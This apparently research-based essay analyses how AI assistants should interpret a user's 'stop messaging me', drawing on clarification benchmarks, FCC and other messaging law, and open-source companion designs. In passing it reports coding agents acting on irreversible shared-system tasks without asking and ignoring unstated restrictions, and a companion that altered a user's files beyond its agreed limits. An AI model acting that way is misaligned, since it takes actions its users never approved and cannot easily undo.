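Older models almost never asked what the user meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 trivia questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, they nearly always answered, and the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant background text made them ask even less. An assistant with a long record of Mara's habits might likewise become too confident to ask.

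Newer models ask more often, but they don't reliably ask when it matters. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, and varied how clearly each instruction identified what to change. The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the software running it. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own software and 10.5% in another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's software gives the model an explicit way to ask.

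The agents asked more often when several files or systems fitted the description, but they were hardly more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the consequences were small and contained, and in 64.0% when the task involved shared systems and a mistake would be irreversible. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't. By the formula above, an agent should also weigh how much harm a mistake would do. An assistant that behaved like these agents might ask Mara which shopping tips she meant but cancel her medicine reminders without asking.

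In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in five recent models run in four programs. They took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the background information or the restrictions on what the agent could do. The 20,160 runs also included fully specified versions of the tasks. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in an average of 26.6% of runs in one program and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

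Huang and colleagues estimated that giving agents full information whenever they asked would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a restriction was missing, largely because agents rarely asked about restrictions. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with a missing restriction but complied with the unstated restriction in only 4.7% of runs. This is worrying because a stop request is also a restriction, although Mara's assistant has at least received her request.

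Instructing a model to clarify may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to do so either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. Training seems to work better. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worthwhile. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first.

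Companies also have reasons to have their assistants ask fewer questions. OpenAI said in December that its dots had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. This suits Mara if the assistant treats the reminders she set up as permission already given, but less so if it relies on the permission she gave when she signed up, which her complaint may have withdrawn.

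None of these experiments involved people asking an assistant to stop writing to them. The results show that models differ widely in how often they ask, but not how often they should ask someone like Mara.

### Four ways to respond

The assistant could respond to "stop messaging me" in four ways. The table shows what each would mean for Mara, who sent this message at 9:40 pm and has a reminder due at 10.

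| Procedure | What she gets straight away | Shopping tips until she answers | 10 pm reminder if she says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before changing anything | A question | Continue | Sent |
| Stop broadly, then ask once | A notice and a question | Stop | Not sent |
| Stop and state the reading | A notice of what stops and what continues | Stop | Sent |
| Act silently | Nothing | Stop | Sent |

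Asking before changing anything protects the reminder, but Mara's request has no effect until she answers the question. If another tip arrives at 9:50, she will reasonably think the assistant ignored her. A company that profits from the tips also benefits from any delay in her answer, because it can keep sending them until she does.

Stopping messages broadly and then asking what she meant takes her words most seriously, but it could make her miss a dose. She has a reminder due in 20 minutes, and if she puts her phone away after sending her message, she won't see the question. If she had no alerts of her own, this would be a good choice, because a few hours without tips or briefings would hardly matter.

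The assistant can stop the messages the user probably meant and tell her so without needing a reply. In Mara's case, it stops the tips, keeps the reminders, tells her both things and explains how to change them. If it guessed wrong, she can see that immediately from the notice and correct it with a short reply. Otherwise, she can ignore the notice.

Acting silently follows her request most literally. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people, too, seldom asked directly about ambiguous wording in instructions and often just went ahead. In one case, a person following building instructions didn't ask what "the same thing" meant and later found that a lot of the work had to be mirrored. Unlike a builder, who can see a mistake, Mara can't see that the assistant has cancelled her briefing, and if the reminder arrives at 10 without explanation, she may think the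 assistant has ignored her.

The model can compare the four options for one shopping tip and one reminder, each with a 60% chance that Mara wants it stopped. Assume that a notice adds a loss of only 0.2, because it needs no answer, and that Mara corrects a wrong guess 30% of the time. The expected losses are then 2.2 for stating the reading, 2.7 for asking first, 2.8 for acting silently and 4.5 for stopping broadly. Nearly all the loss from stopping broadly comes from the missed reminder. The other three results are too close to rank with any confidence, since the inputs are invented, but the loss from asking first rises by 1.2 with each further tip that arrives before she answers.

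Stating its interpretation therefore seems the assistant's best default. It should also ask a question when its best guess could easily do serious harm, as with the 90% case of "stop everything". Silence is better if Mara writes "stop, and don't reply to this". Where an app allows it, a tick or thumbs-up beside her message would acknowledge it as LookOut's nod did, without making her phone buzz.

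### What to write back to Mara

A good reply to "stop messaging me" would be "I've stopped the shopping tips and morning briefings. I'll still send your medicine reminders. If you reply 'all', I'll stop those too." It confirms that something has already changed and names each kind of message, so the user can spot a mistake, such as a cancelled briefing they wanted, before the next one is due at 7 am.

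A bad reply would be: "Sorry to hear that! My tips have saved you £46 this year. Would you like fewer messages, a short break or different deals?" It doesn't say that anything has stopped, and none of its three options is what she asked for. It also doesn't mention her medicine, the one subject where a misunderstanding could really hurt her.

After "not now", the assistant could reply "OK, nothing more about shopping tonight", or add a thumbs-up. It has little reason to ask how long she means, because the snoozing figures already suggest waiting until morning, and she would lose only a discount if that is wrong. The 10 pm reminder can arrive as usual without the assistant mentioning it.

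A bad reply would be: "No problem! When should I remind you? The sale ends at midnight, so how about 11:30?" Although this looks like a clarifying question, it assumes that Mara wants another message and uses the deadline to hurry her. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proactive assistant with a simpler response to refusal. If the user rejects its proposal, it drops the plan and goes back to observing.

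A direct question makes more sense if Mara sends "stop messaging me" at 10:01 pm, in reply to the medicine reminder. The assistant could answer, "OK. I've stopped the shopping tips. Should I stop your medicine reminders for good, or just for tonight?" The next reminder isn't due until 8 am, so she has ten hours to reply. If she doesn't, the assistant should send the 8 am reminder, because she may only have meant that she had taken tonight's dose.

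The assistant should ask any question in the same reply that acknowledges the request. The question then adds only a line to a message Mara was getting anyway, which is why *q* can be as low as 0.3. A separate text an hour later would be another unwanted message. If there is a 60% chance that she wants no reminders or other unprompted texts, the expected harm of that text would be 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, twice what her answer would prevent. She is also most likely to answer while she is still holding her phone. US rules on automated texts similarly allow companies to send a single confirmation.

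The assistant should also ask in the channel she used. If she complains by text and the assistant asks by email, she may not see the question in time, and she may feel that the assistant has followed her to another channel. If she later opens the app herself, a line in the settings showing what is on and off would be harmless, since it doesn't interrupt her.

Finally, the assistant mustn't use the question to persuade Mara to keep getting messages. She has decided that she wants fewer, and the assistant needs to learn only which ones. Persuasion also makes her answer unreliable. If the assistant asks "Are you sure you want to miss out on savings?" and she gives in, the assistant still doesn't know what she meant. A company could easily disguise this kind of persuasion as clarification.

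Mara may still need to know what she would lose. When she wrote "stop everything", she could easily have forgotten the medicine reminder she had set up. The assistant can say once, "That will also stop your 10 pm medicine reminder", as long as stopping it takes her no more effort than keeping it. The assistant should not describe the discounts she will miss, because she never asked to hear about them.

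## How do rules for companies settle the same ambiguity?

Banks, clinics and shops sent automatic messages long before AI assistants did, and their customers told them to stop in much the same words. Regulators had to decide what a "stop" covers, how long it lasts, and what a company may do when it isn't sure what the customer meant. Companies and consumer groups argued over these decisions, so many of the reasons for them are on record. But most of the rules concern marketing, automated calls or debt collection, and they may not apply to a personal assistant.

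### Whether the rules reach an assistant

The most detailed rules come from the FCC, which regulates calls and texts under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The act generally requires a company to have a person's consent before sending them a robocall. The FCC's draft order of September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, uses "robocall" to mean any call or text sent with an autodialer, and any call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice.

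Mara's assistant probably doesn't use an autodialer when it texts her. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and the assistant is texting one customer whose number it already has. Its app notifications and Slack messages aren't phone calls or texts. The TCPA might well apply if the assistant called Mara about the headphones instead, although her objection would be the same. *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026), by the law firm Kelley Drye, counts AI-generated calls among those with an artificial voice.

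A company could therefore comply with every rule below and still misread her. The rules are useful mainly as worked-out answers to requests like hers, along with the arguments behind them.

### When one "stop" was going to mean everything

In 2015 the FCC decided that people could revoke their consent to robocalls and automated texts in any reasonable way that clearly expressed their wish, even if the company preferred another method. Its later order, *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024), addressed how much such a request covers and added paragraph (a)(10) to section 64.1200 of the federal telecommunications rules. Under that paragraph, a person who used any reasonable method had "definitively revoked" her consent, and the company had at most ten business days to stop the calls and texts.

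Under what lawyers call the "revoke all" rule, if a customer replied "stop" to her bank's payment reminder, the bank would also have to stop texting her login codes and appointment reminders. Only messages that didn't need consent, such as emergency calls, could continue.

That part of the rule has not taken effect. In March 2025, a month before it was due to begin, trade associations for banks and lenders told the FCC that their members would struggle to pass a "stop" from one business unit to all the others. The FCC postponed the requirement to 11 April 2026, then in January 2026 postponed it again, to 31 January 2027. Electric utilities had said they would need "substantial funds, personnel resources, and time" to change their systems. The FCC had also begun asking the public in October 2025 whether it should change the rule, and it didn't want companies to pay for systems they might never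 need.

Companies objected on their customers' behalf as well as their own. Banks argued that people who were tired of payment reminders would lose fraud alerts, and health-care organisations and utilities supported a change for similar reasons. They feared that the rule would make every company read requests too broadly. The Kaiser records give that fear some support, since a patient's "stop" reply to a holiday campaign also ended their appointment reminders by text.

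The bankers' own evidence was weaker. According to the FCC, the American Bankers Association cited a survey in which 62% of respondents worried that the rule would make their bank stop sending all messages, including fraud alerts. That worry doesn't show what people mean when they text "stop". The fraud alert example was also partly out of date, because since 2015 the FCC had let banks send these alerts without consent to numbers their customers had given them, up to three per incident over three days. A bank that met the conditions could presumably have kept sending fraud alerts to a customer who had stopped everything else.

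### What a company could ask, and what silence meant

Paragraph (a)(12) of the 2024 order covers how a company may reply to a request to stop. Manatt's *FCC Adopts Revocation Rules* says this paragraph took effect on 4 April 2024, about a year before most of the other changes. A company could send one text confirming that it had received the request, as long as the text contained no marketing. JD Supra reported that the company generally had to send this text within five minutes. A company that took longer had to show that the delay was reasonable.

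If the customer had agreed to several kinds of text, the confirmation could also ask whether she meant to stop all of them. If she didn't answer, the FCC required the company to treat her silence as a refusal of all further robocalls and automated texts, according to America's Credit Unions' *TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2024).

Oddly, the delay to "revoke all" meant that a company could have to stop more messages if it asked what a person meant and got no reply than if it never asked. Suppose a patient replied "stop" to a clinic's payment reminder in the summer of 2025. If the clinic didn't ask her anything, it could stop the payment reminders and keep sending appointment reminders, because the FCC had waived the duty to stop both. If it asked "Do you mean all our texts?" and she didn't reply, it had to stop both. The FCC stressed in January 2026 that the waiver affected only paragraph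 (a)(10), not its other rules on withdrawing consent.

On a plain reading, then, a clinic could keep sending more of its messages if it guessed what a patient meant than if it asked. The FCC presumably didn't intend this, since it had written the two paragraphs to work together. While "revoke all" was due to take effect, asking could only preserve messages that would otherwise stop, so companies had every reason to ask. Once the FCC suspended "revoke all", asking could only reduce the messages they could send. No one seems to have counted how many companies stopped asking.

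Silence is some evidence for the broad reading, as it was when Mara ignored a question, but the FCC's rule applied that inference to every message, no matter how important. If the rule had governed Mara's assistant, she would have lost her 10 pm medicine reminder because she put her phone down at 9:41.

### The narrower rule of November 2026

FCC commissioners voted unanimously on 30 September 2026 to replace the "revoke all" rule before it took effect. The new rules take effect on 25 November, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026). The FCC refused a request for twelve months to prepare.

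Under the new paragraph (a)(10), the scope of a "stop" request depends on the message it answers. If that message was informational (containing no advertising or telemarketing), the company may apply the request "only to the specific category" of message it answered, as quoted in Legal 500's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules For Informational Calls, Seeks Comment On Further Changes* (2026). If the message was marketing, the company must end all its automated marketing calls and texts.

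The FCC called the old approach "overinclusive". It reasoned that people who stop one kind of informational message may not know they are stopping the rest. It admitted that some people will now have to send more than one request, but judged this burden minimal.

Suppose the new rule covered Mara's assistant. Her "stop messaging me" was a reply to a text about cheaper headphones, which is almost certainly an advertisement. All shopping tips by text would have to end, not just those about headphones, but the medicine reminders could continue. The assistant reached the same provisional reading earlier by weighing how each mistake would affect her. A morning briefing sent by text would be harder to classify, because it would contain advertising too if it mentioned price cuts. The company would then have to remove the price cuts or stop sending the briefing.

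Now suppose Mara sends the same three words at 10:01 pm, in reply to the medicine reminder. The company may stop the reminders, the only messages she had asked for, and keep texting her about toasters. This is because, as Kelley Drye points out, a request about informational messages doesn't automatically withdraw consent to marketing. Whatever Mara meant, it is hard to imagine that she wanted the marketing to continue.

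The rule also leaves companies to decide what a category is. National Law Review's *FCC Narrows the TCPA "Revoke All" Rule* (2026) notes that the FCC gave examples, such as payment reminders and outage notices, but no definition, and advises companies to define categories they could defend as reflecting the customer's clear intent. The narrow reading is optional, so a company may still stop all messages. But a company that wanted to keep writing could divide its messages into many small categories. Similarly, an AI assistant that treated sleep, diet and exercise advice as separate categories could require three refusals from someone who wanted no more advice of any kind.

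### The stop-all option that the FCC left out

Consumer advocates had asked for a safeguard against this. The National Consumer Law Center backed the narrower reading only if each message made clear that a "stop" covered just that type of message and the company offered an automated way to stop all messages. Even the American Bankers Association proposed requiring some way to stop them all.

The FCC adopted the narrower reading without either condition. One industry commenter had complained that a compulsory stop-all option would burden companies, and the FCC asked for further comments on whether the benefit to consumers would outweigh that burden. The question remains open, with replies due by 28 December 2026. Bass, Berry & Sims' *FCC Replaces TCPA "Revoke All" Rule* (2026) notes that no commenter opposed changing "revoke all". Some of the support depended on a safeguard the FCC hasn't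 adopted, which makes that unanimity less impressive.

Without the safeguard, Mara could text "stop" to a reminder, believe she had stopped all the company's messages, and discover her mistake when the next one arrived. Under the old rule, her "stop" could also have blocked a fraud alert, and she would have had no way to notice. The FCC's change therefore has the advantage of replacing a mistake she couldn't notice with one she could, though a stop-all option would also have made the noticeable mistakes less common.

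Two more questions the FCC has left open also bear on Mara. The first is whether a "stop" applies to every phone number on a customer's account or only to the number it concerns. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, wants the FCC to confirm that it applies only to that number. This may suit a family that shares an account, since one person's refusal shouldn't stop outage warnings to the others. It suits Mara less well if she has two phones and one assistant, because the assistant could keep messaging her on the other phone.

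The second issue is whether companies may ask for clarification. In its September draft, the FCC kept the single confirmation text and the five-minute presumption but removed the clarifying question and the rule about silence. National Law Review reports that the FCC is now considering whether to let companies ask which category a person meant. The banks, debt collectors and consumer advocates who wrote jointly to the FCC in June 2026 would restore the rule that an unanswered question stops all messages. The utilities object that silence may not reflect what the customer wants. Both sides have a point, and they probably have different messages in mind. It is reasonable to stop a newsletter when a customer doesn't answer, but not warnings of an imminent power cut.

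Courts may not follow the FCC. National Law Review's *How Will the FCC's New TCPA Rules Change Call and Text Opt-Outs?* (2026) reports that some have recently limited the FCC's authority under the TCPA. People who sue over unwanted texts often argue that a "stop" to one kind of message covers every kind, and a judge could still agree.

### Set words in place of plain language

The FCC made another change in November that matters more for requests like Mara's. Companies used to have to honour a refusal expressed in any reasonable way. Now a company may choose one or more of three methods and ignore requests made any other way. The methods are a voice or keypress menu on a call, a reply text with a set word, and a website or phone number for refusals. A company that chooses reply texts must accept seven words ("stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe"), but it only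 has to mention one in each message, as in "Reply STOP to opt out".

"Stop messaging me" contains other words besides one of the seven, and the text of the rule doesn't settle whether it counts. Neither "leave me alone" nor "not now" would bind a company that had chosen set words. Companies that choose no exclusive method must accept any reasonable request, and if they dispute one, the outcome depends on all the circumstances.

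The FCC gave practical reasons. Companies said that staff often had to read non-standard requests by hand, which was slow and expensive. They also complained that some people worded refusals so that software would miss them, then sued when the texts continued. Steptoe's *Order Out Of Chaos* (2026) describes a "cottage industry" of such cases and welcomes the new rule as protection against them. Judges had also begun to lose patience. Mondaq's *One Text To Rule Them All (Maybe)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal court in California invited a company to consider seeking early judgment or sanctions against a man who had apparently omitted the wording of his opt-out message from his complaint.

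Neither reason applies well to an AI assistant. Reading plain language is now almost no burden for software that specializes in it, and an assistant that can compare two pairs of headphones can almost certainly understand "leave me alone". A deliberately obscure message could still confuse it, but it can ask what the person meant, which the older keyword systems couldn't.

A set word still has one advantage because it works every time without interpretation. Namvarpour and colleagues wanted a safeword for companion chatbots for much the same reason. The sensible arrangement is for an assistant to guarantee that one word always works and to interpret everything else as well as it can. The FCC's rule permits this but doesn't require the assistant to interpret anything beyond the set word.

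### How other laws answer

An older FCC rule, in paragraph (d) of the same section, requires each telemarketing company to keep its own list of people who have asked it not to call. Unless a person says otherwise, her request covers that company, and it covers affiliated companies only if she "reasonably would expect them to be included" given the caller's name and the product it was selling.

This test depends on what the customer sees, not on how the company is organised. That would suit assistants, whose users seldom know which team or partner is behind a message. For robocalls, the joint letter of June 2026 proposes instead that a division count as a separate caller if it obtained its own consent and always presented itself under its own name. Under a rule like that for assistants, a company could give its assistant's shopping feature its own name and manner, and Mara's "stop" to the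 assistant might not apply to it.

A do-not-call request lasts five years. Privacy World's *FCC Proposes Amendments to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2025) reported that an early draft of the FCC's 2025 proposal would have dropped the duty to keep these lists for that long, but the published version left the duty unchanged. People who tell a salesman to stop calling don't have five years in mind. The FCC had to set a time limit because a company often needs no consent to make a live sales call, so a request to stop is an exception to what the company may normally do. Robocalls generally do require consent, so once a person withdraws it, the company must wait until she gives it again.

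An assistant's suggestions look more like the first case because Mara allowed them when she signed up, so by that logic her refusal does not expire.

**Email.** The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which governs commercial email in the United States, lets a sender offer a menu of message types to stop or keep. The menu must include an option to stop all of the sender's commercial email, which is very close to what the consumer advocates wanted from the FCC. Federal rules also forbid senders from requiring more than a reply email or a visit to a single web page to opt out. The sender has ten business days to comply, and the opt-out lasts until the recipient agrees to receive the messages again. It doesn't cover receipts and similar messages about an existing purchase.

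A menu avoids much of the guesswork because the user picks the scope. It works less well as an answer to someone who has already said "stop". If Mara's assistant replied with a list of eight options and kept sending tips until she chose one, it would be using the menu to delay doing what she asked.

Of these laws, Regulation F, which has applied to US debt collectors since November 2021, comes closest to covering a request like "not now". Collectors may not contact people at a time or place they know, or should know, is inconvenient. Under the official commentary, a person who uses the word "inconvenient" has said enough. Other words may also be enough in context, and the collector may ask follow-up questions. If the collector knows nothing else about the person, it must treat any time before 8 am or after 9 pm as inconvenient. By that default, the headphones text at 9:40 pm would have been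 too late even before Mara said anything.

The regulation also lets people refuse one channel at a time. Someone who tells a collector not to text her has not refused its letters or calls. The collector may confirm an electronic opt-out once, in a message that contains nothing else. If she later writes to the collector through the channel she refused, it may reply there once, much as the assistant should still answer Mara's question about the weather. To end nearly all contact, she has to tell the collector in writing.

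Debt collectors get these narrow readings partly because their claim on a person remains when she stops answering, whereas a shopping assistant has no such claim. If Mara told the assistant "stop texting me" and it sent the same tips on Slack instead, it would comply with the wording of Regulation F but annoy her just as much.

In the EU, Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person object at any time to a company's use of their personal data for direct marketing. The company must then stop using the data for that purpose, and it can't argue that its own interests outweigh the person's. UK law includes the same right. Under the UK regulator's guidance, people can object in speech or writing and don't need any special wording, whereas the FCC lists seven keywords.

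The GDPR is also more likely than the American rules to apply to an assistant, because it covers uses of personal data through any channel. Much would depend on whether a given tip counts as marketing, which the company would have trouble denying if it earns a commission on the headphones. Mara didn't say whether the assistant should also stop watching prices, but an objection also stops any profiling done for the marketing. If the assistant was watching the price of headphones only to promote them to her, it would have to stop that too.

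### The answers side by side

The table shows how each rule treats a request when the person hasn't specified what she means. "Not covered" means the rule has no provision on the point, so a company has to work it out from the rest of the law.

| Rule | What "stop" covers by default | How long it lasts | May the company ask what she meant? | If she doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC's 2024 plan ("revoke all" never applied) | All robocalls and automated texts that need consent | Until she consents again | Yes, once, in the confirmation text | Everything stops |
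| FCC from November 2026, reply to an informational message | That category, if the company chooses | Until she consents again | Under consideration | Under consideration |
| FCC from November 2026, reply to marketing | All the company's automated marketing | Until she consents again | Under consideration | Under consideration |
| FCC do-not-call lists | The company's telemarketing, and that of affiliates she would expect | Five years | Not covered | Not covered |
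| CAN-SPAM | The sender's commercial email, or the types she picks | Until she consents again | Yes, by a menu with a stop-all choice | If she picks nothing, emails continue |
| Regulation F | The time, place or channel she objects to | No set end | Yes, follow-up questions | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 21 | All use of her data for the company's direct marketing | No set end | Not covered | Not covered |

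### Which mistake each rule guards against

The rules agree most about marketing. A person who objects to one advertisement doesn't have to object separately to ads for other products, unless she has chosen a narrower option from a menu. Lawmakers evidently think she loses almost nothing by missing an advertisement, so they can interpret her objection broadly. In the earlier formula, that loss is a very small *B*, which leads to the same broad reading of Mara's reply. Of the six readings of her reply, these laws most clearly reject "drop the headphones."

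The rules agree much less about useful messages. The FCC went from the broadest reading to one of the narrowest in under three years, after companies and consumer groups persuaded it that people would lose messages they needed and often didn't intend to stop everything. In effect, it gave more weight to *B* and lowered its estimate of *p*, the chance that a person meant to stop the message. It based the lower *p* on comments from industry and the bankers' survey, which measured people's worries rather than what they mean by "stop". A company with an assistant can estimate *p* better, because it can see which messages a user reads and what she has complained about before.

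Some provisions have nothing to do with what the user means. The ten-business-day limit gives large companies time to pass a request between departments. A single assistant can stop its own tips within a second, so two more weeks of tips would be inexcusable even where the law allowed them. The FCC is considering a limit of seven business days, which would still be far too slow for Mara. The FCC's keywords likewise protect companies from lawsuits and the expense of reading replies, to the disadvantage of people who refuse clearly in their own words.

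None of these rules was written for a message like Mara's medicine reminder. An appointment reminder comes closest, but the clinic decides to send it, and the patient has at most agreed. Mara chose the subject, channel and hour herself. A law that sorts messages into marketing and information would group her reminder with a notice that her electricity bill is ready, even though the reminder was her idea.

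## How do current assistants and models handle these requests?

The law leaves most of the interpretation to the assistant's developer. Depending on the developer, Mara's "not now" might start a timer that the software enforces or be saved as a note in a file about her. She couldn't easily tell which, because either could keep her phone quiet for a few days.

### What a "no" turns into

Companies rarely publish the code that controls when their assistants send messages, but some developers do. For *A Life of Its Own*, Ziyue Feng, Qing Xiao and Hong Shen inspected the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions, four were assistants, one was both, and three were components that supply memory or timed wake-ups to other agents. The researchers chose the twelve from 93 eligible projects for their interesting differences, so the results don't show how common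 any design is.

They also read the code without running it, so their findings show what developers set the software up to do. A running agent might behave differently. An AI coding tool drafted the notes on three of the projects, and two of the researchers checked those drafts against the code.

N.E.K.O, a companion app that invites users to play small games, has the simplest response to a refusal. If someone declines an invitation, the app waits longer before sending another. This rule covers only game invitations. Applied to shopping tips, it would handle Mara's "not now" fairly well, since it would delay the next tip and change nothing else. But if she said "stop messaging me", she would still get another tip after a longer wait.

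The assistant Leon uses a language model to judge whether a reply was a refusal. If the model decides it was, code makes similar suggestions rarer and lengthens the wait between them. The researchers point out that a hesitant "maybe later" could be misread in either direction. If the user meant "later" but the model interprets this as a refusal, Leon holds back suggestions she would have welcomed. Suggestions keep coming as before if the model takes a polite refusal to mean "later". Both errors can occur even when the code works correctly, because it acts on the model's judgment.

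Even when Leon correctly recognizes a refusal, its response may not be enough. It makes suggestions less frequent, which is reasonable for someone who finds them too frequent, but a person who has said "stop" wants none. Leon's classifier distinguishes only between refusal and no refusal, so Leon can't adjust its response to the six plausible meanings of Mara's "not now".

The assistant GAIA relies on its prompt, which tells the model not to repeat offers the user has declined. Unlike a timer, a model can recognise that a text about earphones repeats an offer of headphones. But no code stops the model if it doesn't follow the instruction. The companion app Miru files refusals in its record of the relationship, but a refusal has no set effect, because the effect depends on how the model later interprets the note. Mara's "not now" might lead Miru to write less often, or it might lead to more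 apologetic messages, which wouldn't help her much.

### Whether code or the model has the final say

An assistant can record a user's refusal correctly and still send the message. In some of the twelve projects, code can block a message from the model. Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. In others, the model alone determines whether a message is sent. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction to end an outdated background task without notifying anyone, but no code enforces it.

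The riskiest design is in dylan-heartbeat, an add-on that wakes a companion after a period of silence to decide whether to message the user. The model has to produce a particular marker to stay quiet, and the add-on normally sends anything else it writes to the user's phone without further checks. If the user has asked for quiet and the model writes, "She wants to be left alone, so I won't message her," without the marker, the add-on could send her that sentence even though the model interpreted her request correctly.

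*A Life of Its Own* recommends storing refusals as rules that code enforces, and sending nothing unless the model has actively decided to write. Both suggestions seem right for requests like Mara's. Code can block everything labelled "shopping tip", but a model has to apply the label, and someone has to decide what happens to a morning briefing that mentions a price cut in its fourth paragraph. The model should therefore work out what a message contains, and code should block it if Mara has stopped that kind.

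The same researchers interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, nine of whom described theirs as romantic partners. In nine of the ten setups, the companion could write first. Several women set limits by agreement. One had an understanding that her companion would consult her, but it generally did so only afterwards. Firm limits tended to follow an accident. Another woman's companion changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, after which she restricted it to reading files. A third kept correcting the same mistakes, then lost patience and used that model less.

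These women had chosen a close relationship with software they set up themselves, so they were probably more forgiving than someone who gets unwanted texts about headphones. If they waited until something went wrong to set a firm limit, most ordinary users will too. Mara shouldn't have to get three unwanted texts before learning that her first "stop" was only advice to the model.

### When the user goes quiet

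People who ask an assistant to stop often then say nothing for days, and developers interpret that silence in opposite ways. According to Miru's prompt, silence may signal restraint, but a long absence may signal coldness. The prompt suggests a brief hello when the user has been quiet for a long time or hasn't replied, although code still checks whether the message may be sent.

Meta's reported rule in 2025 was much stricter. The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* relayed a Business Insider story based on training materials from Alignerr, a data company working with Meta. The rule applied to chatbots that users designed in Meta's AI Studio. A chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days. It could then send one follow-up, and had to stop if the person didn't answer. Meta declined to say which of these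 features were already available to the public.

If Mara writes "stop messaging me" and then ignores her phone for four days, her silence would count as a possible reason to write under Miru's prompt, even though it is consistent with her request. Under Meta's rule, she would get at most one more message. Even one is too many after a plain "stop", but the limit reduces the harm when the software has failed to recognise her request.

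The rule gives more protection to people who don't reply than to people who do. The Decoder describes no provision for a user who replies "stop" or "not now". If the count of five includes every message, a person who wrote "not now" five times in a fortnight would qualify for more contact. Any rule of this kind should exclude refusals from the count.

Meta's rule also wouldn't suit reminders. People often read "take your medicine" and take it without replying. An assistant that stopped after one unanswered message would end Mara's reminders within a day, so silence should be a reason to stop suggestions, not reminders.

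### What people can change in OpenAI's products

When Pulse, ChatGPT's daily set of cards, launched in September 2025, users could ask for particular topics or give a card a thumbs up or down. OpenAI said they could easily view or delete their feedback history, so someone who had rejected a card could find that reaction and remove it. These controls may have changed since. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, listed two articles about dots and none about Pulse.

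Dots do more than Pulse, but users can see less of what a dot has learned. The day after dots launched, Search Engine Journal reviewed the help pages and found that users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories. They could reset the dot, which deleted all its memories along with its conversations and scheduled tasks.

In December, OpenAI gave users a better view of a dot's work. According to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they can open the dot's profile to see what is in progress across ChatGPT, Slack and text, and what the dot is watching in the background. They can also delete tasks they no longer want. A new Privacy Center gathers the choices about what a dot can access and do. But Engadget reported that people still couldn't delete individual memories. They could ask the dot not to use certain information, or they could delete the dot.

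Suppose Mara's assistant were a dot. The table shows what each option would probably do, going by these descriptions.

| What Mara does | Shopping tips | Medicine reminders | What she can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the dot "no more deals" | Stop, if it understands and remembers | Should continue | Whether tips arrive, but not what it stored |
| Deletes the task that watches prices | Stop, unless the dot spots bargains some other way | Continue | The list of tasks |
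| Turns off texting | Continue in the app and Slack | No longer arrive by text | The texting setting |
| Pauses the dot | Stop | Probably stop too | Whether the dot is paused |
| Deletes the dot | Stop | Stop | Nothing, because the dot is gone |

Telling the dot is the only option in the table that lets Mara say everything she might mean. For example, she could say "no shopping texts after nine, but keep my medicine reminders", and no switch offers exactly that. But the result is also harder for her to check than with any other option. She can easily check that a task has been deleted, but deleting one helps only if she can tell which task the headphones text came from.

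Texting has its own setting, which OpenAI puts in the dot's profile. But the text thread shares its memory with the app, so a preference Mara states by text should carry over to the app, whether or not she wanted it to.

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a dot at any time, which seems to suit a request like "not now". But if pausing stops all of the dot's work, Mara would have to give up the 10 pm reminder to avoid a text about headphones. Texans faced the same choice with emergency alerts, as did office workers with Moveworks.

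Dots also have Custom Rules, which adjust what a dot may do on its own. A rule from Mara such as "never text me about shopping" would work only if the software treats messaging her as an action that needs permission, and Custom Rules seem to be mainly about actions such as sending an email for her. Custom Rules can't loosen the built-in limits on what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which a dot reads connected sources and saves private notes before anyone asks. A dot that has stopped messaging Mara about headphones might therefore still be reading her shopping receipts. Search Engine Journal noted that disconnecting an app prevents new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved.

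The hardest problem is correcting a mistake. Suppose the dot has wrongly concluded that Mara dislikes reminders in the evening. She can tell it that it's wrong, but she can't open its memory to see whether anything has changed. If it keeps making the mistake, her last resort is to delete the dot and set up her medicine reminders again. Even that may not work, because a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's own memory, which is separate and isn't cleared when she deletes the old dot. If the same mistake is stored there, the new dot could pick it up.

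ChatGPT's own memory is easier to inspect. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a German-language guide, explains that users can check and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI began rolling out the current version in June 2026. According to Caswell's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (2026), it builds a profile that can include things the user never typed, and OpenAI admits that users can't see all of it. Deleting a chat doesn't erase the memories derived from it, as Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reported. Kosmo adds that to remove a piece of information, users must correct the memory and also delete its sources, such as old chats and files.

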